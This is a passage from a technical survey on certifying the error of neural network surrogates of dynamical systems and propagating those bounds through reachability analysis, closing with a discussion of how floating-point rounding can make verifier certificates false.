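Because this equation is linear, the same reasoning holds for any starting state x, with every number multiplied by x. Ten steps then give

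0.3665x ≤ φ(x) ≤ 0.3685x.

This is a linear relaxation of the flow, which is what a verifier needs. It bounds the distance between the surrogate 0.5x and the flow by 0.1335, and the true maximum is 0.1321. An enclosure that gave only a range for the whole domain, 0 to 0.3685, would reintroduce the dependency problem, and the error bound would rise to 0.5 because the surrogate ranges from 0 to 0.5.

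Enclosures also tend to grow from step to step. If one step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is 1.41 times as wide, and the next step starts from this larger box. Tools such as Flow\* reduce this growth by carrying Taylor models instead of boxes through the steps.

### From a certified residual to a solution error

A surrogate can also approximate the solution of a differential equation directly. A physics-informed neural network does this by training on the equation itself, without examples of the solution. The true solution is unknown, so a verifier cannot subtract it from the network's output. It can, however, compute the residual, which is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. For an approximation N(t) to a solution of dx/dt = F(x), the residual is

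r(t) = dN/dt − F(N(t)).

The residual depends only on the network and the known equation, so tools such as dReal and linear bound propagation can bound it over the whole domain. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a bound also limits the error in the solution. Small residuals at the training points are not enough, as the paper shows by constructing functions whose residual is zero at every training point although the error reaches 1 between the points.

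Even a residual bound that holds everywhere needs a further ingredient, a stability condition. This is a proof that the solution error is at most a known constant times the residual. For a differential equation in time, Mukherjee and colleagues use Gronwall's inequality, which limits how fast two nearby solutions can separate. If a is the error at the start, R the certified residual bound, T the length of time and L a Lipschitz constant of F, then

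solution error ≤ a e^(LT) + R (e^(LT) − 1)/L.

For the earlier example dx/dt = −x, starting at 1, the approximation N(t) = 1 − t + t²/2 has residual t²/2, which is at most 0.5 up to time 1. With a = 0 and L = T = 1, the formula gives an error bound of 0.859, although the true maximum error is 0.132. The formula allows for errors that grow at rate L, whereas this equation makes them shrink. Accounting for this shrinkage replaces the factor e − 1 with 1 − e⁻¹ and gives a bound of 0.316 from the same residual.

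The exponential soon makes the bound useless as the time span grows. In Mukherjee and colleagues' example, L = 5 and T = 2, so e^(LT) is about 22,000 and a residual of 0.001 would allow a solution error of 4.4. To avoid this, they suggest validated integration, which encloses the solution over a short interval, bounds how the variables affect one another within that enclosure, and repeats. They used this approach for a network that follows one solution of the Van der Pol oscillator for one unit of time. Across five versions of the equation, the larger of the bounds for the two variables ranged from 0.017 to 0.232. These bounds are 54 to 363 times the errors they measured against a standard numerical integrator.

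The same formula can certify a step map without computing the flow if the network takes both the starting state x and the time t as inputs. The verifier bounds the residual for every x in the domain and every t up to the step length, and it bounds the initial error N(x, 0) − x. If L = 5, the step is 0.1, the residual is at most 0.01 and the initial error is zero, then ε = 0.0013. The constant L must hold on a region that contains both the true and the approximate trajectories.

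Some equations have much better stability constants. For Poisson's equation on a unit square, a standard problem with no time variable, Mukherjee and colleagues use the bound

solution error ≤ boundary error + 0.125 × residual.

The certified values are 0.0000174 for the boundary error and 0.0321 for the residual, so the network is within 0.00403 of the true solution everywhere. The measured error was 0.0018. Certifying the residual took 45 minutes.

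For other equations, a bound on the residual alone gives no useful bound on the error. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, considers the Lyapunov equation, whose solution V(x) is the total cost that a system accumulates as it travels from x to its resting point. The error in an approximation to V is the residual added up along that trajectory over infinite time. Using dx/dt = −x with a cost of x², Liu constructs a residual that never exceeds an arbitrarily small limit but fades so slowly that its total is infinite. Liu therefore bounds the residual relative to the cost. If the residual is at most 10% of the cost at every state, the approximation is within 10% of V everywhere. The theorem also requires that trajectories starting in the domain stay there and converge to the resting point.

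The norm used to measure the error also matters. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, certify networks that solve the heat and wave equations. They divide space and time into cells, evaluate the residual at the centre of each, and add a proven allowance for how much it can vary within the cell. This gives a rigorous bound on the residual's root-mean-square size, which they convert into an error bound using known constants. They describe the resulting bounds as true but often pessimistic. For the heat equation with rough initial data, the result bounds the root-mean-square error over space at each time. The error could still be large in a small region, so this bound can't serve as the ε in a bound that must hold at every point.

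### Lookup tables

Engineers often store a model as a table of inputs and outputs. A table has finitely many entries, so a program can compare the surrogate with every one of them. This proves a bound at the listed inputs, but the reference model usually must also be defined between them. An interpolation rule supplies those values, so f includes both the table and the rule.

Suppose a table lists the outputs 0, 0.25 and 1 for the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1. The one-neuron surrogate matches all three entries exactly, yet its worst error depends on the rule:

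| Rule between entries | Table's output at x = 0.6 | Surrogate's worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight segments | 0.4 | 0 |
| Parabola through the three entries | 0.36 | 0.0625 |
| Nearest entry | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The nearest-entry rule makes the output jump from 0.25 to 1 at x = 0.75. A continuous surrogate can't reproduce the jump, so its worst error is at least half the jump's height, or 0.375, however well it is trained.

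If straight segments join the table entries, checking the error at the entries is enough wherever the surrogate is affine between neighbouring entries, because the error is then also affine and is largest at one of those entries. In several dimensions, a common rule is multilinear interpolation, which blends the values at the corners of each cell. If the surrogate is affine on a cell, the error there is largest at a corner.

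This shortcut fails when a neuron switches inside a cell. The function max(0, x − 0.25) also matches the table at 0 and 0.5, but at x = 0.25 it returns 0, whereas the straight segment between those points gives 0.125. The verifier must split such cells where the neuron switches or encode them in a mixed-integer program.

The number of table entries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of points in a sampling grid does. With eight inputs and 100 values per input, checking every entry at a million comparisons per second would take about 300 years.

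### One network against another

When the reference is a neural network, the verifier has complete access to it. One can combine both networks into a single network that computes their difference, as Xiang and Shao do, but general verifiers often perform poorly on the result. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tried to prove that a network differs from an identical copy by less than a small tolerance. One established tool, DeepPoly, could not prove it however long it ran, and another, ReluVal, gave no answer after several hours. Both tools approximate neurons in each copy separately, so they suffer from the dependency problem.

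ReluDiff tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. Let y₁ and y₂ be the values in corresponding layers of the two networks, and let δ = y₁ − y₂. If the next layer has weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, the difference becomes

W₁δ + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the new layer's contribution. The difference between a ReLU's outputs lies between 0 and the difference between its inputs. For identical networks, every term is zero in every layer, and Paulsen and colleagues obtained the proof in less than a second.

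They also give a small example of how tracking the difference directly helps when two networks are similar but not identical. One network computes max(0, 2.1x) and the other max(0, 2x), for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting their separate ranges puts the difference between −2 and 2.1. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1x, so tracking it directly gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. The true range of the output difference is 0 to 0.1.

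If the bound is still too wide, ReluDiff tests some inputs for a real violation, then splits the input region along the axis expected to tighten the bound most, based on the two networks' gradients. Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. It proved 745 of them, while no other tool proved more than 413.

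*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the method's bounds by approximating the difference after each ReLU more accurately. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, rebuilt the method with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. When one value is subtracted from another, the terms they share can cancel, as with Taylor models. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the gain with two copies of a small network, whose difference zonotope is exactly zero.

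Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other verifiers and found a median speed-up of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. But deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a given ε of each other is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

These tools are most useful when the second network is an edited version of the first, for example with some weights removed or rounded. ReluDiff requires identical structures, while VeryDiff requires the same number of layers but can pad narrower ones with zeros. Padding doesn't make the weights similar, though. When two networks are trained separately, the tenth neuron in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other, so the term (W₁ − W₂)y₂ is about as large as the values themselves and most of the advantage disappears.

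In the compression benchmark of Mathiesen and colleagues, the reference model is a neural network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, trained to predict the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations, 0.02 units of time ahead. A separately trained student network with five layers of 128 neurons approximates it. The student has 66,947 parameters instead of 4,205,571, a reduction of 98.4%.

Mathiesen and colleagues bounded the large network on each box with CROWN and compared the student with those bounds, using a tolerance of ε = 0.6 on a domain 60 units wide in each direction. This is the run of 3,504,327 boxes mentioned earlier, and it took 89 hours and 13 minutes, or about a tenth of a second per box. They report that the algorithm certified boxes or split them further, but not what share of the domain it certified. The benchmark therefore shows that the method can process a reference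 with millions of parameters, but not that the student is within 0.6 of it everywhere.

Even a complete certificate would not bound the student's error relative to the Lorenz equations. The large network was trained on trajectories from a numerical integrator, and no proof bounds its error relative to either the integrator or the exact flow. If the large network were wrong by 5 at some state, a student within 0.6 of it would be wrong by at least 4.4 there.

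Such errors are plausible in parts of the domain. Each training trajectory had 32 time steps, and over that time the Lorenz equations shrink any volume of states several thousandfold. Most of the training states therefore came from a small part of the domain. The student trained on states drawn evenly from the whole domain, so it learned to copy the large network even where that network had little training data. Since the Lorenz equations are known, a verifier could instead compare the student with an enclosure of their exact flow.

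### Black-box simulators

A black-box simulator takes a state and returns the next one, but its user can't inspect the code. Without further information, no finite number of runs gives a sound error bound over a continuous domain. Suppose a method runs the simulator a million times and returns an error bound of 0.1. A second simulator could return the same outputs on those million inputs but have a narrow spike of height 1,000 somewhere between them. The method would make the same runs and return the same bound, which would be false for the second simulator.

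Choosing each run based on earlier results doesn't help, because the earlier results are identical too. Knowing that the simulator is continuous or even smooth doesn't help either, since a spike can be both. The covering argument gives a bound only with a proved Lipschitz constant.

The equations behind a simulator can sometimes be used to derive a Lipschitz constant for it. If the simulator solves dx/dt = F(x) exactly and F has Lipschitz constant L, Gronwall's inequality shows that the output after time T, as a function of the initial state, has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(LT). For L = 5 and T = 0.1, this is about 1.65, which is small enough to be useful. For T = 2, it is about 22,000, and every state would have to be within half a millionth of a sample to keep the simulator's contribution to the error bound at 0.01. A real simulator also has an integration error, which needs its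 own bound.

Exhaustive testing is possible if the simulator has few enough possible inputs. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer making a million runs per second could try them all in 72 minutes. Three 64-bit numbers have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations, which is too many to test.

Access to the source code removes the main obstacle, because a verifier can replace each operation in the program with one that acts on ranges or Taylor models. Branches and loops are still difficult to handle. If a box contains states that take different branches, the verifier must follow each branch and combine the results, and the output may jump where the program switches between them. If the number of loop iterations depends on the state, as in an integrator that adjusts its own step size, the verifier must prove a limit on that number or enclose the results for every possible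 number of iterations.

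## Turning the error bound into an inflated reachable set

A certified error bound covers one evaluation of the surrogate, but safety questions usually concern a whole trajectory, where the error at one step changes the input to the next. To account for this, a verifier treats the surrogate's error as a disturbance at every step, or at every instant in continuous time.

### The soundness theorem

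If |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X, then every trajectory of f that stays in X is also a trajectory of the surrogate N with an added disturbance whose size never exceeds ε.

For a step map, the disturbed surrogate is

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ) + dₖ, with |dₖ| ≤ ε.

To prove the theorem, take any trajectory of f that stays in X and set dₖ = f(xₖ) − N(xₖ). Then N(xₖ) + dₖ = f(xₖ) = xₖ₊₁, so the trajectory satisfies the equation. Each xₖ is in X, so the error bound applies and |dₖ| ≤ ε. In continuous time, the same proof works with d(t) = dx/dt − N(x(t)), which equals f(x(t)) − N(x(t)).

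The disturbance is the correction that turns the surrogate's output into the reference's, not random noise. The correction at each state is unknown, so the verifier has to account for every correction of size up to ε.

Abate and colleagues prove the continuous version and point out that f need not be Lipschitz. One of their non-Lipschitz models shows why this matters:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = √x

From x = 0 and y = 0, this system can stay at rest forever or follow x = t⁴/144, since both satisfy its equations. A simulation started at exactly that state would produce only the first trajectory. The theorem applies to each trajectory separately, so the reachable set of the disturbed surrogate contains both.

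Every trajectory of f that stays in X is also a trajectory of the disturbed surrogate. So if we prove that the disturbed surrogate has no trajectory that goes from the initial set to an unsafe state while staying in X, then f has none either. The disturbed surrogate may have such a trajectory even when f doesn't, because most of its trajectories use disturbances that f never produces.

Verifiers apply N to the whole set of initial states, widen the result by ε in every direction, and repeat. If the current set contains every state that f can reach after k steps, the next set contains every state that f can reach after k + 1. Xie and Alanwar (2026) use this induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, with a method that replaces the nonlinear parts of a system with polynomials. Their program returns "PROVEN" if the sets satisfy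 the specification and "UNKNOWN" otherwise. On some of their test systems, switching to a more accurate type of polynomial changed the answer from "UNKNOWN" to "PROVEN".

### Two steps of the running example

Suppose the one-neuron system starts between 0.6 and 0.7. On this interval the surrogate is 1.5x − 0.5, so it predicts a range from 0.4 to 0.55. Widening this by 0.0625 at each end gives 0.3375 to 0.6125.

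The second step starts from the widened range. The surrogate always increases with x, so the verifier only has to evaluate it at the two ends, N(0.3375) = 0.16875 and N(0.6125) = 0.41875. Widening again gives 0.10625 to 0.48125. The reference model's range is 0.36 to 0.49 after the first step and 0.1296 to 0.2401 after the second. The inflated sets contain both ranges, but the second set is more than three times as wide as the range it contains.

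Much of the excess comes from allowing errors that never occur. In this example N − f always lies between 0 and 0.0625, so the reference is never above the surrogate. A verifier that has proved both limits can widen each set only downwards. The first set then runs from 0.3375 to 0.55 and the second from 0.10625 to 0.325. Lowering the surrogate by 0.03125 and using a symmetric bound of 0.03125 gives the same sets.

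Xie and Alanwar recompute the error bound over the current set at each step. On the interval from 0.6 to 0.7, the surrogate is 0.04 to 0.06 too high, so the first set shrinks to 0.34 to 0.51. On that set, the error lies between 0 and 0.0544, so the second set is 0.1156 to 0.265.

| Method | After one step | After two steps | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.36 to 0.49 | 0.1296 to 0.2401 | 0.1105 |
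| Symmetric bound | 0.3375 to 0.6125 | 0.10625 to 0.48125 | 0.375 |
| One-sided bound | 0.3375 to 0.55 | 0.10625 to 0.325 | 0.21875 |
| Bound recomputed at each step | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.1156 to 0.265 | 0.1494 |

If states above 0.4 are unsafe after two steps, the symmetric bound is inconclusive, while the other two bounds prove that the reference is safe.

### Why the verifier must inflate at every step

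Running the surrogate for several steps and adding ε only once at the end can miss states that the reference reaches. In the example, two steps of the surrogate without widening map [0.6, 0.7] to [0.2, 0.325], and widening this final interval by ε gives [0.1375, 0.3875]. From x = 0.6, the reference moves to 0.36 and then to 0.1296, which is below this range.

Adding ε once per step can also fail. From x = 0.8, the surrogate moves to 0.7 and then to 0.55, while the reference moves to 0.64 and then to 0.4096. The gap after two steps is 0.1404, more than twice the certified bound ε = 0.0625. The surrogate has a slope of 1.5 in this region, so its second step magnifies the error from the first.

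If L is a Lipschitz constant of N, each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds at most ε. After k steps, the gap is therefore at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With L = 1.5 and k = 2, this total is 2.5ε, or about 0.156. After ten steps it is about 113ε, or 7.1, although the domain is only 1 wide. If L is less than 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). The surrogate's slope is 0.5 on the left half of the domain, so if both trajectories start together and stay there, the gap between them never exceeds 0.125. A surrogate's usefulness over a long horizon therefore depends on how much it amplifies or shrinks existing errors, as well as on ε.

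### Errors in a vector field

For a vector field, ε bounds the error in the rate of change. Treating it as a bound on the error in the state invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the surrogate is N(x) = 2x and the reference is f(x) = 2x + 0.1, so that ε = 0.1. Starting from x = 0, the surrogate stays at zero, while the reference reaches 0.32 after one unit of time and 2.68 after two. Adding 0.1 to the surrogate's predicted state would miss the reference at both times.

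To see how far the two can separate, let x(t) follow f and y(t) follow N from the same starting state, and let g(t) be the distance between them. The distance can grow no faster than the difference between the two rates, and

|f(x) − N(y)| ≤ |f(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − N(y)| ≤ ε + L g.

The first term on the right is the surrogate's error at x, and the second is the effect of the two trajectories having already separated. The worst case is dg/dt = ε + L g with g(0) = 0, whose solution is

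g(t) = (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

This bound again follows from Gronwall's inequality, with ε in place of the residual. For short times it is close to εt, and the pair of functions above attains it. A Lipschitz constant of f can also be used, provided both trajectories stay in X.

For most systems, the formula soon becomes too loose to use. The jet engine model has a Lipschitz constant of 5.5 on its domain. Even with ε = 0.01, the formula would allow a gap of about 7 after 1.5 units of time, more than three times the width of the domain. Yet Abate and colleagues proved the same model safe over that horizon with a network of only 26 neurons.

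They could do this because they passed the disturbed surrogate to a reachability tool, which tracks how the dynamics stretch and shrink the set. The formula assumes stretching at the maximum rate, even for systems like dx/dt = −x, where trajectories move towards each other.

A verifier can also convert a vector-field error into a step-map error by setting t to the length of one step. With ε = 0.1, L = 2 and a step of 0.1, the error in the state is at most 0.0111 per step. Inflating by this amount covers only the end of each step, so a trajectory could still pass through an unsafe state in between. Xie and Alanwar note that covering the motion within each step requires a separate enclosure.

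### Control inputs

If the reference model has a control input u, the error depends on both x and u, so X must include every input the system might receive. Suppose the reference is f(x, u) = x² + ux and the surrogate is the usual one-neuron network plus 0.5u. With u = 0, the error is at most 0.0625, as before. But at x = 0 and u = 0.2, the reference is 0 and the surrogate predicts 0.1, an error that a certificate computed only for u = 0 would not cover.

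One remedy is to certify the surrogate over a box of states and inputs. The bound then holds for any controller whose outputs stay in the box, including one designed later. But the extra dimensions make certification harder, and the box may contain combinations of state and input that never occur.

The other remedy is to include the controller in the comparison. Li and colleagues write a controller as a function π(x) and substitute it into the dynamics, which gives a map from the state alone:

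g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

For a fixed controller π, a verifier can bound the difference between N(x, π(x)) and f(x, π(x)) over the states. This bound can be smaller than one over all inputs because it excludes inputs that π never produces. It holds only for that controller, so retraining the controller requires a new bound.

### When the inflated set leaves the domain

The error bound applies only inside X, so before each step the verifier must check that the current set lies entirely in X. If every check passes, the induction also proves that trajectories of f stay in X until the final step. The final set may extend outside X because the verifier takes no further step from it.

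In the one-neuron example, the surrogate maps x = 1 to itself, and symmetric inflation gives the interval [0.9375, 1.0625]. This set is sound, but its upper part lies outside the domain, where no error bound is proven.

Continuing from a set that extends outside X, the domain where the error bound holds, can give false results. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = 2x, and let the surrogate be N(x) = 2x − 2 max(0, x − 1). The two functions are identical on X, so any positive ε is a valid error bound there. Above x = 1 the surrogate stays at 2. From x = 0.8 both functions give 1.6, but the next step takes the reference to 3.2 and the surrogate to 2. With ε = 0.01, the second inflated set runs from 1.99 to 2.01 and does not contain the reference value of 3.2.

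A verifier may discard the part of a set outside X if a separate argument shows that f maps X into itself. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 gives a number in the same range, so in the running example the verifier can cut the set back to the range from 0.9375 to 1. The one-sided bound gives this range without a cut.

A similar argument applies to the non-Lipschitz model with dy/dt = √x. A disturbance can push the surrogate's x below zero, where f is undefined. In the reference, y starts at zero or above and never decreases, so x never decreases either. Discarding the part of the set where x < 0 therefore removes no state that the reference can reach.

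Without such an argument, the cut can hide a failure. In the doubling example, the first inflated set runs from 1.59 to 1.61. Cutting it back to X leaves nothing, so a program that doesn't check for this would report that the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Abate and colleagues define trajectories only while they stay in the domain X, and they restrict their definition of safety in the same way. Such a proof therefore covers each trajectory only until it leaves X. To rule out unsafe states after an exit, a verifier can either show that the reachable set never touches the edge of X or count every exit as unsafe.

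### From a ReLU network to a hybrid automaton

Once a network N has a certified error bound, the next step is to compute the reachable set of N plus its disturbance. When Abate and colleagues published their method, tools for continuous-time neural networks could not handle an added disturbance. The method therefore translates each network into a hybrid automaton, for which mature tools already existed.

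If the one-neuron surrogate described a vector field instead of a step map, its automaton would have two modes:

dx/dt = 0.5x + d, for x from 0 to 0.5

dx/dt = 1.5x − 0.5 + d, for x from 0.5 to 1

In both modes, |d| ≤ 0.0625. The system switches between them at x = 0.5, where the neuron turns on or off.

In a larger network, each mode corresponds to one on-off pattern of the neurons. Multiplying the weight matrices, with zeros in place of the neurons that are off, gives the mode's affine equation. The conditions that keep each neuron on or off define the region where the equation applies, and the translation restricts this region to X. Abate and colleagues allow a switch between two modes whenever their regions share at least a corner. This may add switches that cannot occur in the network, but the result is still sound because extra behaviour can only enlarge the reachable set.

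A network with H hidden neurons has 2^H on-off patterns, most of which never occur. The translation finds the possible ones by considering one neuron at a time. If a neuron's switching boundary doesn't cross the current region, the neuron can only be in one state there, so it skips every pattern with the other state. The jet engine network has 26 neurons and therefore about 67 million patterns, but only 8 occur in the domain.

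For each of six models, Abate and colleagues chose a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states and a time horizon. They gave the automaton to SpaceEx and the original equations to Flow\*:

| Model | Horizon | Modes | Network method (seconds) | Flow\* (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | 8 | 215 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | 29 | 219 | 62 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 12 | 308 | no proof after 1,034 |
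| Water tank | 2.0 | 6 | 49 | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | 12 | 19 | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | 32 | 59 | no result |

The network method proved all six models safe. Flow\* used Taylor models of order 10 for the jet engine and steam governor and order 30 for the Exponential model, while every mode of the automata is affine. The water tank's equation, dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, has infinite slope at x = 0, close to where the tank starts. It is one of the three models on which a method based on derivatives breaks down.

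Abate and colleagues say certification is the slowest step. The bound doesn't depend on the initial or unsafe states, so an engineer could reuse the automaton for other safety questions about the model without certifying the network again.

Mathiesen and colleagues have since made that step faster. Their Taylor method certified a steam governor network of the same size in 0.18 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for dReal.

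None of the six models has more than three variables, and Abate and colleagues note that SpaceEx struggles with large numbers of modes.

### Simpler surrogates and larger errors

A more accurate surrogate needs less inflation, but it may be harder to analyse. Edwards and colleagues measured this trade-off for three types of network. Piecewise constant networks give a fixed rate of change in each region, so the researchers analysed them with PHAVer, a tool for automata with such dynamics. They used SpaceEx for piecewise affine networks. Networks of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1, have no separate modes, so the researchers gave their equations to Flow\*.

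The reachable sets cover one unit of time. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error bound is the sum of the bounds for the individual outputs, and the total time includes training and certification.

| Model | Type of surrogate | Error bound | Modes | Reachable set (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Constant | 0.22 | 5.3 | 0.01 | 7 |
| Water tank | Affine | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.08 | 70 |
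| Water tank | Sigmoid | 0.07 | 1 | 4.40 | 18 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Constant | 1.97 | 73.4 | 15.97 | 33 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Affine | 0.12 | 23.8 | 4.41 | 86 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 265.84 | 368 |
| Four-variable tank | Constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 15.84 | 232 |
| Four-variable tank | Affine | 0.80 | 8.1 | 0.13 | 21 |
| Four-variable tank | Sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 29.91 | 133 |

On the one-variable tank, the tool computes the reachable set fastest with the simplest surrogate. On the other two models, it is slower with the piecewise constant network than with the affine one, even though the piecewise constant network has simpler dynamics. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to that network's larger error bound. A large disturbance spreads the set across many regions, and the tool has to follow the dynamics in each of them.

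The constant surrogate's certified bound for the four-variable tank averages 0.64 per variable. Before any refinement, the disturbance alone could move a variable by 0.64 in either direction over the time horizon, in a domain only 1 wide. A reachable set that large could prove very little. Edwards and colleagues did not test specific safety properties in this study, so the times alone don't show which surrogate would prove the most.

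The sigmoid networks have the smallest errors but take the longest to analyse. They are smooth even where the reference model is infinitely steep, so Flow\* can analyse the surrogate of a non-Lipschitz model even when it can't analyse the model itself. Edwards and colleagues also replaced a larger neural network, trained to describe a two-variable system, with simpler certified surrogates. The slowest of these took 138 seconds from training to reachable set, compared with 205 seconds for Flow\* on the original network.

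A single ε for the whole domain makes every mode as uncertain as the worst one. When Edwards and colleagues certified a separate bound for each mode of an affine surrogate of Non-Lipschitz 2, the average bound fell from 0.14 to 0.07. SpaceEx then finished within the time limit in six of ten runs instead of three, though certification took about two seconds longer.

### Propagating sets on a graphics processor

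Recent work has made reachable sets fast enough to compute while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, represent each set in the form

c + Az + I.

Here c is a fixed centre, z is a list of unknowns that range over a box, A is a matrix, and I is an interval that bounds everything the linear part leaves out. The matrix keeps the dependencies between state variables, which a plain box would lose. For ordinary equations, the method uses Taylor models and checks that the remainder interval is large enough. For neural networks, it uses CROWN with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds, so the output has the same form as the input.

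Fixing the size of A lets a graphics processor handle many sets at once. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 variables. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories. The true reachable set is at least as large as this spread, so 1.37 may overstate how loose the computed sets are.

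The sets can still become useless over long horizons. Shen and Chou tested a quadrotor with a neural network controller over horizons up to five times the length of their main test. At the longest horizon, the median computed volume was 18.6 times that of the sampled set, excluding the 42% of trajectories whose computed volume became infinite. Dividing each initial set into eight parts cut the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite results to 24%.

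They also train networks to produce smaller reachable sets by adding set size to the training objective. In their tests, this made the sets much tighter with only a slight loss of prediction or tracking accuracy. The same approach could help a surrogate for a known model, since if the network magnifies errors less, its reachable sets need less inflation at later steps.

The method assumes that the initial state lies in a known box and that the given dynamics are correct, so its sets ignore the error of a learned network. Shen and Chou suggest adding an error estimate from data, which would hold only with a certain probability. If the network imitates a known step map and has a certified error bound ε, a verifier can instead widen I by ε at every step. The resulting sets contain every state that the known map can reach, as long as each set stays inside X before the next step.

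## How a certificate can be wrong in practice

A sound method can still produce a false certificate. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but the verifier, the network and often the reference model are programs that round almost every result. A bound can also be false because of solver settings or a mix-up over which network or model the certificate describes.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

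Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store, so the order of operations can change the final result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a network adds in the first order and a verifier in the second, the verifier can certify that the output never exceeds 0.6 even though the running network's output does.

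A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculation by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which is called outward rounding. In this example, the upper limit becomes 0.6000000000000001, and the network's output stays within it. In general, though, outward rounding only ensures that the limits contain the exact sum. A network that adds the terms in a different order can still produce a result outside them.

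An error in the sixteenth digit rarely matters by itself, but large numbers that cancel can magnify it. Suppose the output layer of the one-neuron surrogate adds 100 million and then subtracts it:

N(x) = ((0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5)) + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In real arithmetic the surrogate is unchanged and ε = 0.0625 is still valid. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding a value between 0 and 1 to one of them has no effect, and the running network returns 0 for every state. At x = 1 the reference gives 1, so the error is 1, which is sixteen times the certified bound.

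Rounding in the network matters only if someone runs the network. When Abate and colleagues turn a surrogate into a hybrid automaton, the network is just a step in a proof, so only the verifier's arithmetic matters, including the multiplication of weight matrices that produces each mode's equation. If a controller evaluates the surrogate while a machine is operating and adds ε to the output, rounding in the network matters too.

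### False certificates that researchers have produced

Three studies deliberately produced false certificates for classifiers, mostly image classifiers. Such a certificate is meant to guarantee that every input within a given distance of a chosen input gets the same label as that input.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just accepted it, found the nearby image that came closest to changing the label, and applied tiny random changes to that image. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network operation, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases they found an image that disproved the certificate. An implementation that trades accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of the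 82.

CROWN avoided false certificates on the darkened images only because its bounds were too loose to certify any of them. But when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves, CROWN also produced a false certificate, and they found counterexamples to it on all five implementations.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier. They built a small network in which one neuron's largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a very large weight. The correct value is 1, but a solver that adds the 1 to ω before subtracting gets 0 and misses part of the network's behaviour. They tried 500 values of a second weight and 17 values of ω, starting at 2^54, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time with each of three solvers. Spreading the large weight over 20 or 50 layers made it harder to notice, and the attack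 still nearly always worked.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. For three normally trained networks, false certificates existed only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search at the standard distances found none for ordinary test images. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled it in the next layer, as in the surrogate above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network labels differently when run. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

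These results suggest that rounding is a small problem for a surrogate with moderate weights and some slack in its bound. The risk is greater when ε is the exact worst error, as when a mixed-integer program runs to completion, because any unfavourable rounding at the worst state then breaks the bound. Badly scaled weights also occur without an attacker, as in the power-flow networks of Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis.

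### Adding a proved margin for rounding

If an engineer certifies an error bound of 0.0625 and uses 0.063 to allow for rounding, the added margin must be proved to cover the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, because the rounding error depends on the network and can be far larger than the margin.

Murray gives a way to compute one. Let D be a bound on how far the floating-point values in one layer can be from the exact values. For the next layer, the bound is

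D_next = αD + β.

The factor α bounds how much the layer can magnify the existing discrepancy, and β bounds the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the layer's values. The calculation starts from D = 0 and holds for every input in a region. It also checks that no value becomes too large for the format, because the rounding formulas would then fail.

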